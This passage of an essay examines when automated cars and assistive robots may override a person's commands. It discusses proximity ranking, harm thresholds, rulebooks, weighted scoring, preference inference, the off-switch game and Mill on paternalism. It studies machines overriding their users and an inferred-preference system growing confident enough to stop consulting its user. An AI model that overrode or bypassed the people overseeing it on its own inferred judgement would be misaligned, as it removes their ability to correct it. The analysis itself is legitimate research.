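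Suppose Ruth feels fine but decides to visit her sister instead, and steers towards the turning. The station is still the car's destination, so her steering conflicts with her plan and the car carries on, following her earlier decision over her later one. The designers could let her cancel the old destination first, but she may pass the turning before she finishes. Cancelling also works only for plans she entered herself, and she may not know about an aim the designers assumed on her behalf.

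The opposite policy, treating every command as a new plan, would be worse. A person's plans could then never block their commands, and Lucy's car would have driven into the wreck. The algorithm needs a way to tell whether a plan has changed, and the proximity scale doesn't provide one.

A conflict between two distal reasons can also leave the car with no permitted manoeuvre. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind Ruth, and her car can make room for it only by crossing the solid line. The duty to let the ambulance through and the ban on crossing are both laws, and neither is clearly more distal, so both pass. Crossing the line breaks one law and staying put breaks the other, so the algorithm permits neither. Ranking laws by how general they are would break the tie, but arbitrarily. A duty not to waste fuel applies to every trip and is more general than a duty to stop at a particular crossing,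 yet few people would rank it higher.

The last difficulty is that the algorithm treats conflict as all or nothing, but most decisions on the road make a crash only slightly more or less likely. If any added risk conflicts with Ruth's goal of arriving safely, the car must refuse to overtake on an open road and arguably must refuse to set off. If only a certain crash counts as a conflict, Lucy's car would have let her drive towards a wreck she had an even chance of missing. The designer has to choose a level of risk between these extremes, and that choice may decide more cases than the ranking does. Small risks also add up. Fifty manoeuvres that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of a crash together carry a risk of about one in 20,000.

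### Letting wishes win by default

A designer could reverse the priority and have the car obey every command, with a list of exceptions. The list might require the car to brake for an obstacle, stop at a red light, and pull over if the driver stops responding. Ruth's car would drop back when she braked. Whether it had already overtaken the tractor would depend on whether the list forbade crossing solid lines.

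This policy is easy to explain to a buyer, and engineers can test the exceptions one at a time. It works less well in situations that nobody thought to list. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash apparently wanted the car to leave him alone, and a car designed to put wishes first would have done so unless it had an exception for inattentive drivers. Exceptions can also conflict, so as the list grows, they need a ranking of their own. For example, braking hard for an obstacle may be dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

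Another option is to replace the list with a limit on harm. Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. The car would override a command only if

H(obey) − H(override) > L

where H is the expected harm of each response and L is the limit. The comparison has to include both responses. Stopping at the side of a fast road is dangerous, so a car that considered only the harm of obeying might refuse to stop for Ruth's chest pain. Subtracting the harm of driving on corrects for this.

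On the country road, the limit gives a different result from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm. If Ruth can see that the oncoming lane is empty for a kilometre, overtaking the tractor adds very little risk, so the car would cross the line when she first asked. The law would matter only as far as breaking it was dangerous in that case. Some people will welcome this flexibility, but others think drivers should obey traffic law even when breaking it would harm nobody. The designer also has to choose L, which has no obvious value, and a small change in the car's risk estimate could switch it between obeying a request and overriding it.

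A threshold can also apply to how well the car serves each person affected. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road where it was not supposed to enter the oncoming lane. Their software continually scored, from 0 to 1, how well the car served three parties: the driver, who wanted to save time; the cyclist, who wanted safety and comfort; and a policymaker, who wanted the car to stay in its lane. If any score fell below 0.7, the car looked for a new path and could relax the rule against entering the oncoming lane.

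Without this supervision, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The simulation shows that a threshold can make a car re-evaluate its path. Suryana and colleagues accept that it does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the choice among new paths to later work.

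The scores also reflect a judgement about what matters. In the simulation, the driver tolerates ten seconds of close following, after which the driver's score falls from 1 to 0.7 in less than two seconds. The policymaker's score drops to 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 metres over the centre line. Less than two seconds of close following beyond the driver's limit therefore counts about as heavily as driving in the oncoming lane. The equations make this weighting easy to check, but someone still has to justify it.

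### Ranking some rules and leaving others unranked

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method they used on cars developed at nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a "rulebook" scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning no violation. Designers rank some pairs of rules by priority and leave others unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

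Suppose Ruth's rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, then keeping to her side of the line, catching the train, and her comfort. Overtaking would please her, but it would break the rule about the line, so the car stays behind the tractor. Whether it drops back depends on how the designers measure violations of the train rule. If they count the minutes by which she misses the train, staying close and dropping back both score zero, so the car drops back for her comfort. If they count total travel time, dropping back scores slightly worse on the train rule, which outranks comfort, so the car stays close however much the mud bothers her.

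The main advantage of a rulebook is that designers rank rules by importance directly instead of inferring importance from how distal a goal is. They can put a medical emergency above punctuality without first deciding which is more distal. They can also leave the ambulance and the solid line unranked if they have no good reason to prefer either. That leaves the case unresolved, but the designers can find the gap before anyone drives the car.

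Filling such gaps takes a lot of work, because a rulebook with 20 rules contains 190 pairs, and each priority may need a justification. When designers rank two rules, the ranking is strict, so a tiny violation of the higher rule outweighs a huge violation of the lower one. Designers can soften this by ignoring small violations, but they then have to decide which violations count as small.

### Adding up scores

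Weighted scoring allows trade-offs that a strict ranking excludes. The designer scores each option on each reason, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The scores below are invented for Ruth's trip. A score of 1 means that an option fully satisfies a reason.

| Reason | Stay close | Drop back | Overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to her side of the line | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Catch the train | 1 | 1 | 1 |
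| Get past the tractor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Get away from the mud | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

If each reason has a weight of 0.25, dropping back scores highest at 0.75, ahead of overtaking at 0.70 and staying close at 0.50. But if the designer shifts just 0.05 of weight from the line to getting past the tractor, overtaking wins by 0.75 to 0.70 and the car breaks the law.

Three of the four reasons are also Ruth's, so equal weights give her three-quarters of the influence simply because she wants more things. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, avoid this by weighting people first and then the reasons each person has. They score a possible path T as follows:

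S(T) = B(w) × [w₁S₁(T) + w₂S₂(T) + … + wₙSₙ(T)]

Here, w₁ is the first person's weight and S₁(T) measures how well the path suits that person. To calculate S₁(T), the software takes a weighted average of the scores for that person's reasons at each moment, then averages the results over the whole path. B(w) is a "balance function" that equals 1 when the weights match an ideal distribution, normally equal shares, and 0 when anyone has no weight. If Ruth and the lawmaker each have a weight of 0.5, and Ruth's three reasons count equally, dropping back scores 0.83 and overtaking scores 0.47.

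Suryana and colleagues tested the formula in another simulation with a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. They adapted the scenario from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. The simulated cyclist rode at 5 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 30, with no oncoming traffic. The car could follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

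With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and following the cyclist scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured overtaking with a large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured following. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change the result. Suryana and colleagues say that the framework reveals tensions between the law and other concerns, and is not an endorsement of breaking the law. They compare the illegal overtake to a driver mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass.

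Surprisingly, the path leaving the cyclist the least room ranked first even though the cyclist had a third of the weight, probably partly because scores were averaged over time. If a close pass reduced the cyclist's score to zero for one second, the average over an 18-second trip would fall by less than 0.06. But that second may be the only part of the encounter that matters to the cyclist. A designer could instead score each path by its worst moment.

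The legal score is also lenient. On this road, with lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane would still score about 0.7 for compliance. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might treat compliance as a yes-or-no matter. The result for equal weights therefore depends heavily on the scoring functions and is weak evidence that close overtaking is the fairest compromise.

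The balance function protects people less than its name suggests, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. It cannot change which path wins unless somebody has a weight of zero, in which case every path scores zero. A cyclist with a weight of 0.01 would formally be included but would almost never affect the outcome.

The alternatives handle the four hard cases differently:

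| Policy | Chest pain against the train | A change of mind | The line against the ambulance | A small added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes first, with exceptions | Stops | Follows the new wish | Leaves the choice to the person unless the list covers it | Accepts it unless the list covers it |
| Limit on harm | Stops, if it counts the harm of driving on | Follows the new wish if the risk is low | Lets the person cross the line if the risk is low | Accepts it up to the limit |
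| Rulebook | Stops, if health ranks above punctuality | Needs to know that the plan has changed | Gives no answer unless designers rank the two laws | Depends on how each rule measures violations |
| Weighted scoring | Stops, if the weights reflect the urgency | Sets the new wish against the old plan | Chooses the higher total | Counts it in proportion |

Rulebooks and weighted scoring do little to help when a person changes her mind. Both can rank a current plan against a current wish, but a plan that Ruth has abandoned should not count at all. The two policies that put wishes first avoid this problem because they never treat her old plan as a reason to refuse a new command. For the same reason, they protect her less from an impulse she will regret.

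### How experts rank the reasons

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories. These included safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local driving customs, environmental responsibility and clear communication with other road users. Others concerned the handover of control and the driver's alertness, which matter mostly in cars that still rely on a person.

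The interviews raise a difficulty for any rule based on distance, because experts placed the same category at several levels of driving. Efficiency could mean choosing a quick route, a distal concern, or not hesitating behind another vehicle, a more proximal one. A car that needs a single position for "efficiency" on the proximity scale would have to determine which kind was meant before it could apply Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm. A single manoeuvre also usually had several reasons behind it.

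The researchers then showed the experts a video and described a passenger on the way to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road where double yellow lines prohibit overtaking. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is visible. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several expected the human to take control and pass the cyclist.

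Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake despite the lines, arguing that waiting could hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and make the cyclist uneasy about the car behind. One expert saw overtaking as the riskier choice, while another thought disrupting the traffic also created risks.

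Suryana and colleagues infer that the experts put safety first, treated the law as conditional, and usually considered efficiency and comfort secondary. They conclude that a fixed hierarchy of reasons would be hard to build into a car. The answers show that specialists can agree that safety is important and still disagree about what it requires. One expert pointed out that a car aiming for zero risk might never move.

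The interviews are weaker evidence for the ranking itself. The researchers recruited the 18 experts, most of them academics, through their own professional networks and referrals. They asked the experts what would happen next in the video and why, so the experts mostly volunteered their views about what the car should do. The ranking comes from the researchers' interpretation of those explanations. The experts also ranked reasons in a separate exercise, but this paper does not analyse it. Even unanimous agreement among engineers and researchers would not settle whether the public or the courts should accept their view.

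Suryana's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), brings the interviews and simulations together. Suryana argues that proximity alone should not determine priorities, because the right order also depends on who is vulnerable and how much risk they face. Suryana puts the safety of vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, first. Compliance with the law remains important but conditional, and other priorities vary with local regulations, traffic, the car's abilities and what individuals expect.

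This ranking is more plausible than one based on distance, since it prioritizes the cyclist's safety because of what the cyclist could lose. But it does not follow from the scoring formula, which with equal weights selected the path closest to the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues also leave open how designers should set the weights and whether the weights should change with the situation. A designer who accepts the dissertation's priority could discard any path that passes too close to a cyclist before scoring the rest. The minimum gap would then be a strict rule, and the weights would affect only the choice among the remaining paths.

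## How a driving system could know a person's deeper goals

All of these policies depend on knowing the person's goals, which a car has to infer because it cannot observe them. If it infers the wrong goals, it will override the person's wishes to serve goals they do not have.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose Ruth's car is driving her home from work on a Friday evening. It could draw on four kinds of evidence about what she wants overall:

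| Evidence | What the car could infer | How the inference can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What she said | She wants to go to the address she entered at six o'clock | She may have changed her mind, and she left out everything she took for granted |
| What she usually does | She prefers the motorway to the back roads | Tonight may be different, or she may dislike her own habit |
| What almost everyone wants | She wants to arrive without a crash | She may not want to give up much time or comfort for slightly more safety |
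| What the designers built in | She wants the fastest route | The designers may have guessed wrong or served the company's interests |

What Ruth said and what she usually does are evidence about her in particular, but a car may have little of either. A robotaxi with a new passenger may have only an address. A car can apply general assumptions to every passenger from the first trip, but they leave out whatever is unusual about Ruth.

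Past behaviour does not show whether a person endorses a habit or wants to break it. A contented gambler and a reluctant one might each have stopped at the casino on forty Fridays. A car that learned from those trips would treat them alike, unless the reluctant gambler had told it that he wanted to stop going.

A general assumption about drivers can be better evidence of a person's goals than that person's own recent actions. Lucy's steering was recent and specific to her, but her car was right to give more weight to the assumption that she did not want to hit anything, which applies to nearly every driver.

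It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a car has understood its driver. For *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, the study of Tesla users mentioned earlier, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 drivers for remarks that linked a manoeuvre to safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The car had failed to do so in all 37 instances in which drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 in which they felt safe. One driver's car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be about ten seconds later. Another driver felt safe despite sudden braking because a foot on the accelerator could quickly override it.

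So a car can do something a driver doesn't expect and still serve the driver's goal, and a driver can feel safe because the car is easy to correct. The interviewees had all joined Tesla's test programme for its "Full Self-Driving" software, so they may be more forgiving than most drivers.

### How much a car has to understand

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that a car would need "semantical intelligence" to recognise people's reasons and notice when they conflict. It would have to understand what the reasons mean, and engineers may not soon be able to build a car that can. They reply that the car does not have to do this alone, because people elsewhere in the system can supply some of the understanding and designers can build some of the responses into roads and rules.

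A pedestrian crossing shows how this can work. When someone who wants to cross presses a button, the lights change and the cars stop. The cars' software represents only a red light, but the cars still respond to the pedestrian's reason because traffic engineers understood it in advance and designed the crossing around it.

The reply works best for widely shared reasons that engineers and lawmakers can foresee. No road layout could show that Ruth has decided to visit her sister. A remote operator could ask her, but the system would then rely on a human's understanding, which may not be available in the few seconds before a turning. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own algorithm also compares a person's wishes with their plans, so some part of the system has to identify both.

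Some overrides, however, require very little knowledge of the person. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler. The handler proposes an action, and the dog obeys or refuses. The handler can tell which actions lead to the destination but cannot tell which of the others are harmful. The dog can tell all three kinds apart. The handler scores 1 for arriving and −1 for coming to harm. The dog scores 1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one.

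Under these rules, the dog does best by refusing harmful proposals and obeying the rest. If a safe way to the destination exists, the two of them reach it, even though the dog scores nothing for arriving. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that an assistant could focus on safety without knowing the person's goal. This fits Lucy's swerve, since her car had to detect the wreck but didn't need to know where she lived.

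The model also has what Hornig and Mirsky call "safety traps", situations in which no action leads to the destination and every harmless action leads to another trap. The assistant can keep scoring for refusing harmful proposals while the person never arrives. For example, a car on a flooded estate could keep its passenger safe by avoiding every hazard but never find a way out. The model also assumes that the assistant is never wrong about harm and that the surroundings do not change, and neither assumption holds in traffic.

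A system needs to know more if it acts earlier. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps that she and Peter Stone proposed for assistants such as guide robots:

1. Adopt standing objectives, such as keeping the person safe.
2. Interpret what the person wants at the moment.
3. Infer how the person plans to get it.
4. Check whether the plan fits both the standing objectives and the person's immediate ones.
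5. If it does not, suggest another plan, ask a question or override the command.

In Mirsky's example, a handler asks a guide robot to take the next turning, which is safe but leads to a crossing that the handler cannot safely use. A robot that only recognised immediate harm would obey and then refuse at the crossing. A robot that inferred the plan could suggest another route straight away, which would protect the handler and still get them to their destination. However, inferring the plan carries a greater risk of error, because the robot has to guess what the handler will do several streets later.

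### Why inferring preferences can beat obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the main formal argument for acting on what people want instead of what they command. In its model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot decides each time whether to comply. Both aim at what is best for the person. Only the person knows her preferences, but she sometimes gives an order that does not serve them.

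The value of an action a depends on its features, such as how long a route takes and how smooth it is:

value(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Here, φ₁(a) is the amount of the first feature and θ₁ is how much the person cares about it. The robot can see the features but has to infer the weights from her orders. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to

exp(value(a)/β)

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders at random. For example, if one route is worth 3 to her and the only alternative is worth 1, she asks for the better route 88 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 73 per cent of the time when β is 2.

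A robot that obeys every order carries out all of a person's mistakes, but one that infers her preferences from her earlier orders as well as the latest is less affected by an occasional slip. If Ruth has chosen the smoother of two roads on 29 trips and asks for the rougher one on the thirtieth, a driving system that infers her preferences might conclude that she has made a mistake and take the smooth road.

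Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot in this model does at least as well, on average, as an obedient one, and does better unless the person never makes mistakes. The first part is true almost by definition, because the best robot could always choose to obey. The more informative result is that a robot can improve on the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually improve on her orders, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

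The model has limits when applied to cars. It counts only the value of what the robot does, so disobedience carries no penalty unless being obeyed is itself one of the features. A model that recorded only speed, comfort and safety would classify Lucy's choice to drive by hand as an error. The weights also stay fixed, so the model can't represent a person whose preferences change.

### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

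The guarantee holds only if the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues examine two ways the model could be wrong.

The robot might misjudge β, which describes how error-prone the person is. If it uses maximum likelihood, it chooses the weights that make her past orders most probable. A wrong β then multiplies all the weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The theoretically best robot is more sensitive to this error because it combines her orders with prior assumptions about her preferences, and β affects how much it relies on the orders. A robot that uses maximum likelihood will also follow a new user's first order if any robot that acts on inferred preferences would.

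A more serious problem arises when the model omits something the person cares about. Suppose Ruth's car records only the speed and smoothness of a route. Of the three routes it offers, she picks the one exactly halfway between the other two on both measures. No pair of weights on speed and smoothness makes that route better than both alternatives, so the car treats her choice as a mistake. But she picked it because the other two go through a tunnel and she is afraid of tunnels.

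In the simulations, robots whose models of a person's preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A car's designers should therefore include a feature such as tunnels in its model, even if most passengers will never care about it.

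Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot starts by obeying every order for a trial period. For each order separately, it finds the preferences that best explain the order and checks whether those preferences would lead to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this test. If it often fails, it is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. The check would give Ruth's car a reason to stop correcting her, though it could not reveal that the problem was tunnels.

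"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. It says a car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Because the command is the same in both cases, the car has to detect who gave it, and data about the owner's favourite routes would not help it do that.

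### When the car should leave the choice to the person

A car that has inferred what a person prefers could disobey them, or it could propose what it has inferred and let them decide. *Should Robots be Obedient?* builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot that can act at once or give a human the chance to switch it off. If the human is reasonably rational and the robot is uncertain what she wants, the robot does better by giving her that chance.

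Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a passenger would like a detour, in which case it would be worth 3 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would dislike it, in which case it would be worth −2. Taking the detour without asking is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average. If the car asks first and she always judges correctly, the average rises to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because she turns the detour down whenever she would dislike it. But if she judges wrongly 40 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.76, and the car would do better to take the detour without asking. With these numbers, asking is better only if she is wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time.

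In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a machine that learns a person's preferences from her choices between pairs of options, though she sometimes chooses at random when the options are nearly equal. They find that the machine has a reason to leave the decision to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain about her preferences. This is worrying if the machine's model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about. After enough trips, Ruth's car could become confident about her preferences without ever having considered tunnels, and would then have no reason to consult her.

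### How sure the car needs to be

A designer can work out how likely a mistake has to be before an override is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the person's immediate wish is a mistake, in the sense that it conflicts with what she wants overall. Overriding her gains G if the wish was a mistake and loses L if it was not. Compared with obeying, the expected benefit of overriding is

pG − (1 − p)L

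This is greater than zero when p(G + L) is greater than L, so the car should override her only if

p > L/(G + L)

The values of G and L below are invented, and only their relative size matters. If someone asks the car to stop, overriding the request means continuing to drive.

| Situation | G | L | Override only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy steers towards what may be a wreck | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
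| A passenger says "stop here" two streets from home | 2 | 20 | 91% |
| A passenger says "stop here" in the fast lane of a motorway | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| A passenger who may be seriously ill says "stop here" two streets from home | 2 | 1,000 | 99.8% |

In Lucy's case, a needless swerve would do little harm and a crash would do a great deal, so the car should swerve even if the apparent wreck is probably a bank of fog. The passenger who asks to get out near home may have mistaken the street, and driving on would then save her a short walk. But she may also feel sick or have seen a friend, and ignoring her request would then be far worse than making her walk. The car should stop unless it is almost certain that she is mistaken.

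The threshold is useful only if p is estimated accurately, and p can be surprisingly low when the danger is rare. Suppose a wreck blocks the lane in one of every 10,000 situations the car checks. Its sensors detect 99 per cent of wrecks but also report a wreck in 1 per cent of clear lanes. A reported wreck therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. That is above Lucy's threshold of 0.5 per cent, so under the rule the car should swerve, even though about a hundred swerves will be needless for every one that avoids a wreck. If each needless swerve might cause another accident, L could be 20 instead of 5. The threshold would then be about 2 per cent, and the car should not swerve on that evidence alone.

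A car with more time can ask. If the delay and annoyance of asking do harm C, and the person answers correctly, the expected benefit is pG − C. Asking is better than obeying when p is greater than C/G, and better than overriding when p is less than 1 − C/L. For the passenger two streets from home, if C is 0.5, asking is the best choice when p is between 25 and 97.5 per cent. Lucy's car would have hit the wreck while it waited for an answer, so C was at least as large as G and asking was pointless.

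### Asking, explaining and offering an alternative

A passenger who says "stop here" may mean this exact spot or the next safe place, and she may be saying it because she has arrived or because she is about to faint. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a similar problem by simulating a robot that receives commands of uncertain risk, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or propose something safer. Asking for clarification halves the typical error in its estimate of the risk.

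In a simulation, removing dangerous actions from a robot's options in advance eliminated unsafe compliance, while training methods that penalised harm tended to make the robot overcautious. Explaining refusals helped to sustain trust. People who rated written scenarios trusted a robot most when it refused but offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley for a crate. Similarly, a car asked to stop on a narrow bridge could say that it cannot stop there but will pull into a lay-by 300 metres ahead. This is indirect evidence about cars, because the robots worked in homes and warehouses and the simulation calculated trust from a formula fitted to the ratings.

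*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that there is no point in letting a machine refuse commands unless it can give considered reasons for doing so. It also argues that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others, and notes that examining every command would make machines less efficient. Giving reasons also helps a car that is unsure of its passenger's goals. If the car explains that the bridge is the reason it isn't stopping, she can reply that she is having chest pains, which the car may have had no other way to find out.

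A medical emergency can change what a passenger wants from a trip. Mirsky imagines an automated car that exceeds its speed limits because a passenger is having a medical crisis. Speeding helps the passenger only if the car has correctly identified the crisis and the nearest hospital is the right destination. Someone who has stopped breathing may need the car to stop so that another passenger can help, and someone who is carsick needs neither the hospital nor the speed. The words "I feel terrible" fit all of these cases, and an unconscious passenger cannot answer questions. A car that cannot tell these cases apart could still connect the passenger to a human operator or call an ambulance, and a false alarm would do little harm.

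### Whether there is a true preference to find

So far, a mistake has meant a wish that conflicts with what the person really wants overall. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always something a person really wants overall. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In their view, this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They object that nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent.

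In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who first received the mug and could then sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference seems irrational, but nothing shows which price was correct. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, but that does not establish whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the rational choice.

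A car that tried to learn its passenger's deeper goals would face the same difficulty. The passenger might say at breakfast that she wants to stop at the gym on the way home, and say at six o'clock that she does not. Milli and colleagues' model would treat both answers as imperfect signals of one fixed set of preferences. If no such set exists, the car's estimate only averages what she wanted at different times, and the car has no special reason to follow it over what she says now.

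Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends the economists. He describes a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets them straight afterwards. He thinks her concern, her regret and her knowledge that binges are unhealthy are good evidence that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational, and that we can see this without imagining an inner agent. Infante and colleagues reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that his argument still relies on an inner rational agent.

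A car can avoid most of this dispute because it does not need to know everything its passenger wants. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed relying only on preferences that stay the same across irrelevant circumstances, such as the time of day or how a question is worded. Almost everyone's wish to avoid a crash passes this test. Infante and colleagues themselves accept a similar case, in which energy companies sell the same product at different prices. It is fairly uncontroversial that customers would rather pay less, so a customer who accidentally picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake.

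The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to Lucy's swerve, but it does apply to many smaller decisions. Almost everyone prefers arriving unhurt to crashing, but people may give different answers on different days about how many minutes they would give up for a slightly safer route. If Ruth's answers about the gym depend on when the car asks, there may be no fact about which answer is the mistake, and so nothing for p to measure. In that case, the car should do what she asks now, unless she has told it in advance to hold her to the plan.

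## Overriding people for their own safety

Overriding a driver is easiest to justify when the car acts on a goal that almost everyone shares, such as avoiding a crash. For example, Lucy's car swerves in the fog around a wreck she has not seen. She then pulls over by herself, so the override lasts no longer than the danger.

The argument for the swerve has five premises:

1. Lucy wants to get home safely.
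2. If she keeps steering straight, she will hit the wreck and defeat that aim.
3. She does not know about the wreck.
4. If she knew, she would steer round it.
5. There is no time to tell her and let her do it herself.

The conclusion is that the car serves Lucy by steering round the wreck for her. This depends on two premises that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not state: that she would steer round the wreck if she knew about it, and that there is no time to tell her. A driver who would carry on regardless is not making a mistake that the car can correct for her, and if Lucy has time to react to the beep, the car does not need to steer for her.

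The time a driver has to react depends on the car's sensors. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who can see 30 metres through fog has about two seconds before she reaches an obstacle. Radar that detects the obstacle at 150 metres gives her almost eleven, provided the car tells her right away what it has detected. An early warning from the same equipment the car would use to override her can therefore often make the override unnecessary. The car then needs to swerve only if the warning comes too late or has no effect.

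### The man on the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He says that if someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Mill's reason is that liberty is doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". Lucy does not desire to hit the wreck either. Her car also interferes less than the bystander does, because she still gets home, while the man does not get across the bridge.

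But Mill adds that if harm is not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Other people should warn him and leave the decision to him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Driving systems are rarely certain. On the invented figures used earlier, swerving could be the better choice even though a reported wreck had only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Mill's limit seems to rule out that swerve, but he leaves the decision to the man because the man may have a reason for taking the risk, and Lucy can't have weighed a risk she does not know about. Mill also assumes that a warning is possible, and does not say what to do when the harm is uncertain and there is no time to give one. A short swerve fits his reasoning in that situation, because Lucy has made no decision about the danger for it to overrule.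 It would not fit if she had heard the alarm, looked at the road and driven on.

His exception for people who are too absorbed to think would cover a driver reading a message on her phone. But a manufacturer could easily stretch it to cover most drivers on a familiar road, since most of them are thinking about something else. To keep the exception narrow, a designer would need evidence that the driver has missed the specific hazard ahead.

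### Why the car let her drive in fog

If the car could drive Lucy home safely, it is odd that it allowed her to take the wheel in fog. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that the autopilot might have been safer, but they answer that no regulation or other more distal reason ruled out manual driving.

This answer overlooks Lucy's plan to get home safely, which is a distal reason she already has. If that plan can override her steering at the wreck, it is unclear why it doesn't also override her choice to steer in the fog. Their two-rule algorithm should not need a government.

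One way to repair the answer is to look at the size of the risk. Suppose Lucy's chance of a serious crash on this trip is 1 in 20,000 if she drives by hand and 1 in 100,000 if she uses the autopilot. Driving by hand is five times as dangerous, but she would still arrive safely 99.995 per cent of the time. If she steers straight at the wreck, she has almost no chance of arriving safely. A designer could say that driving by hand in fog makes her slightly less likely to achieve her goal, while steering into the wreck defeats it. The designer would still have to choose the level of risk at which her goal counts as defeated.

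Lucy's knowledge probably explains the difference better. She can see the fog, she knows she is driving by hand, and she has a reason, even if it is only that she dislikes the autopilot. In Mill's terms, she can judge whether that reason is good enough, but she has made no judgement about the wreck. So the car should tell her anything she doesn't know about the trip that might change her mind, such as ice on the next hill, and then let her choose again.

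The car's ability to swerve also makes it more reasonable to let Lucy drive by hand in fog, because she keeps most of the experience she wants with less of the danger. Someone who cares about her freedom to drive therefore has a reason to favour a car that will occasionally override her.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin suggests that one party acts paternalistically toward another when it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes this will benefit them. When a car overrides a person, the interfering party is presumably whoever designed the override.

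It is debatable whether the swerve meets any of these conditions. Mill would deny that it interferes with Lucy's liberty. She may have consented by buying a car she knew could do this, just as people consent when they ask a friend to take their car keys after two drinks. Someone who borrows her car has not consented in that way. The swerve also protects anyone still inside the wreck, so its designers could defend it without mentioning Lucy's welfare.

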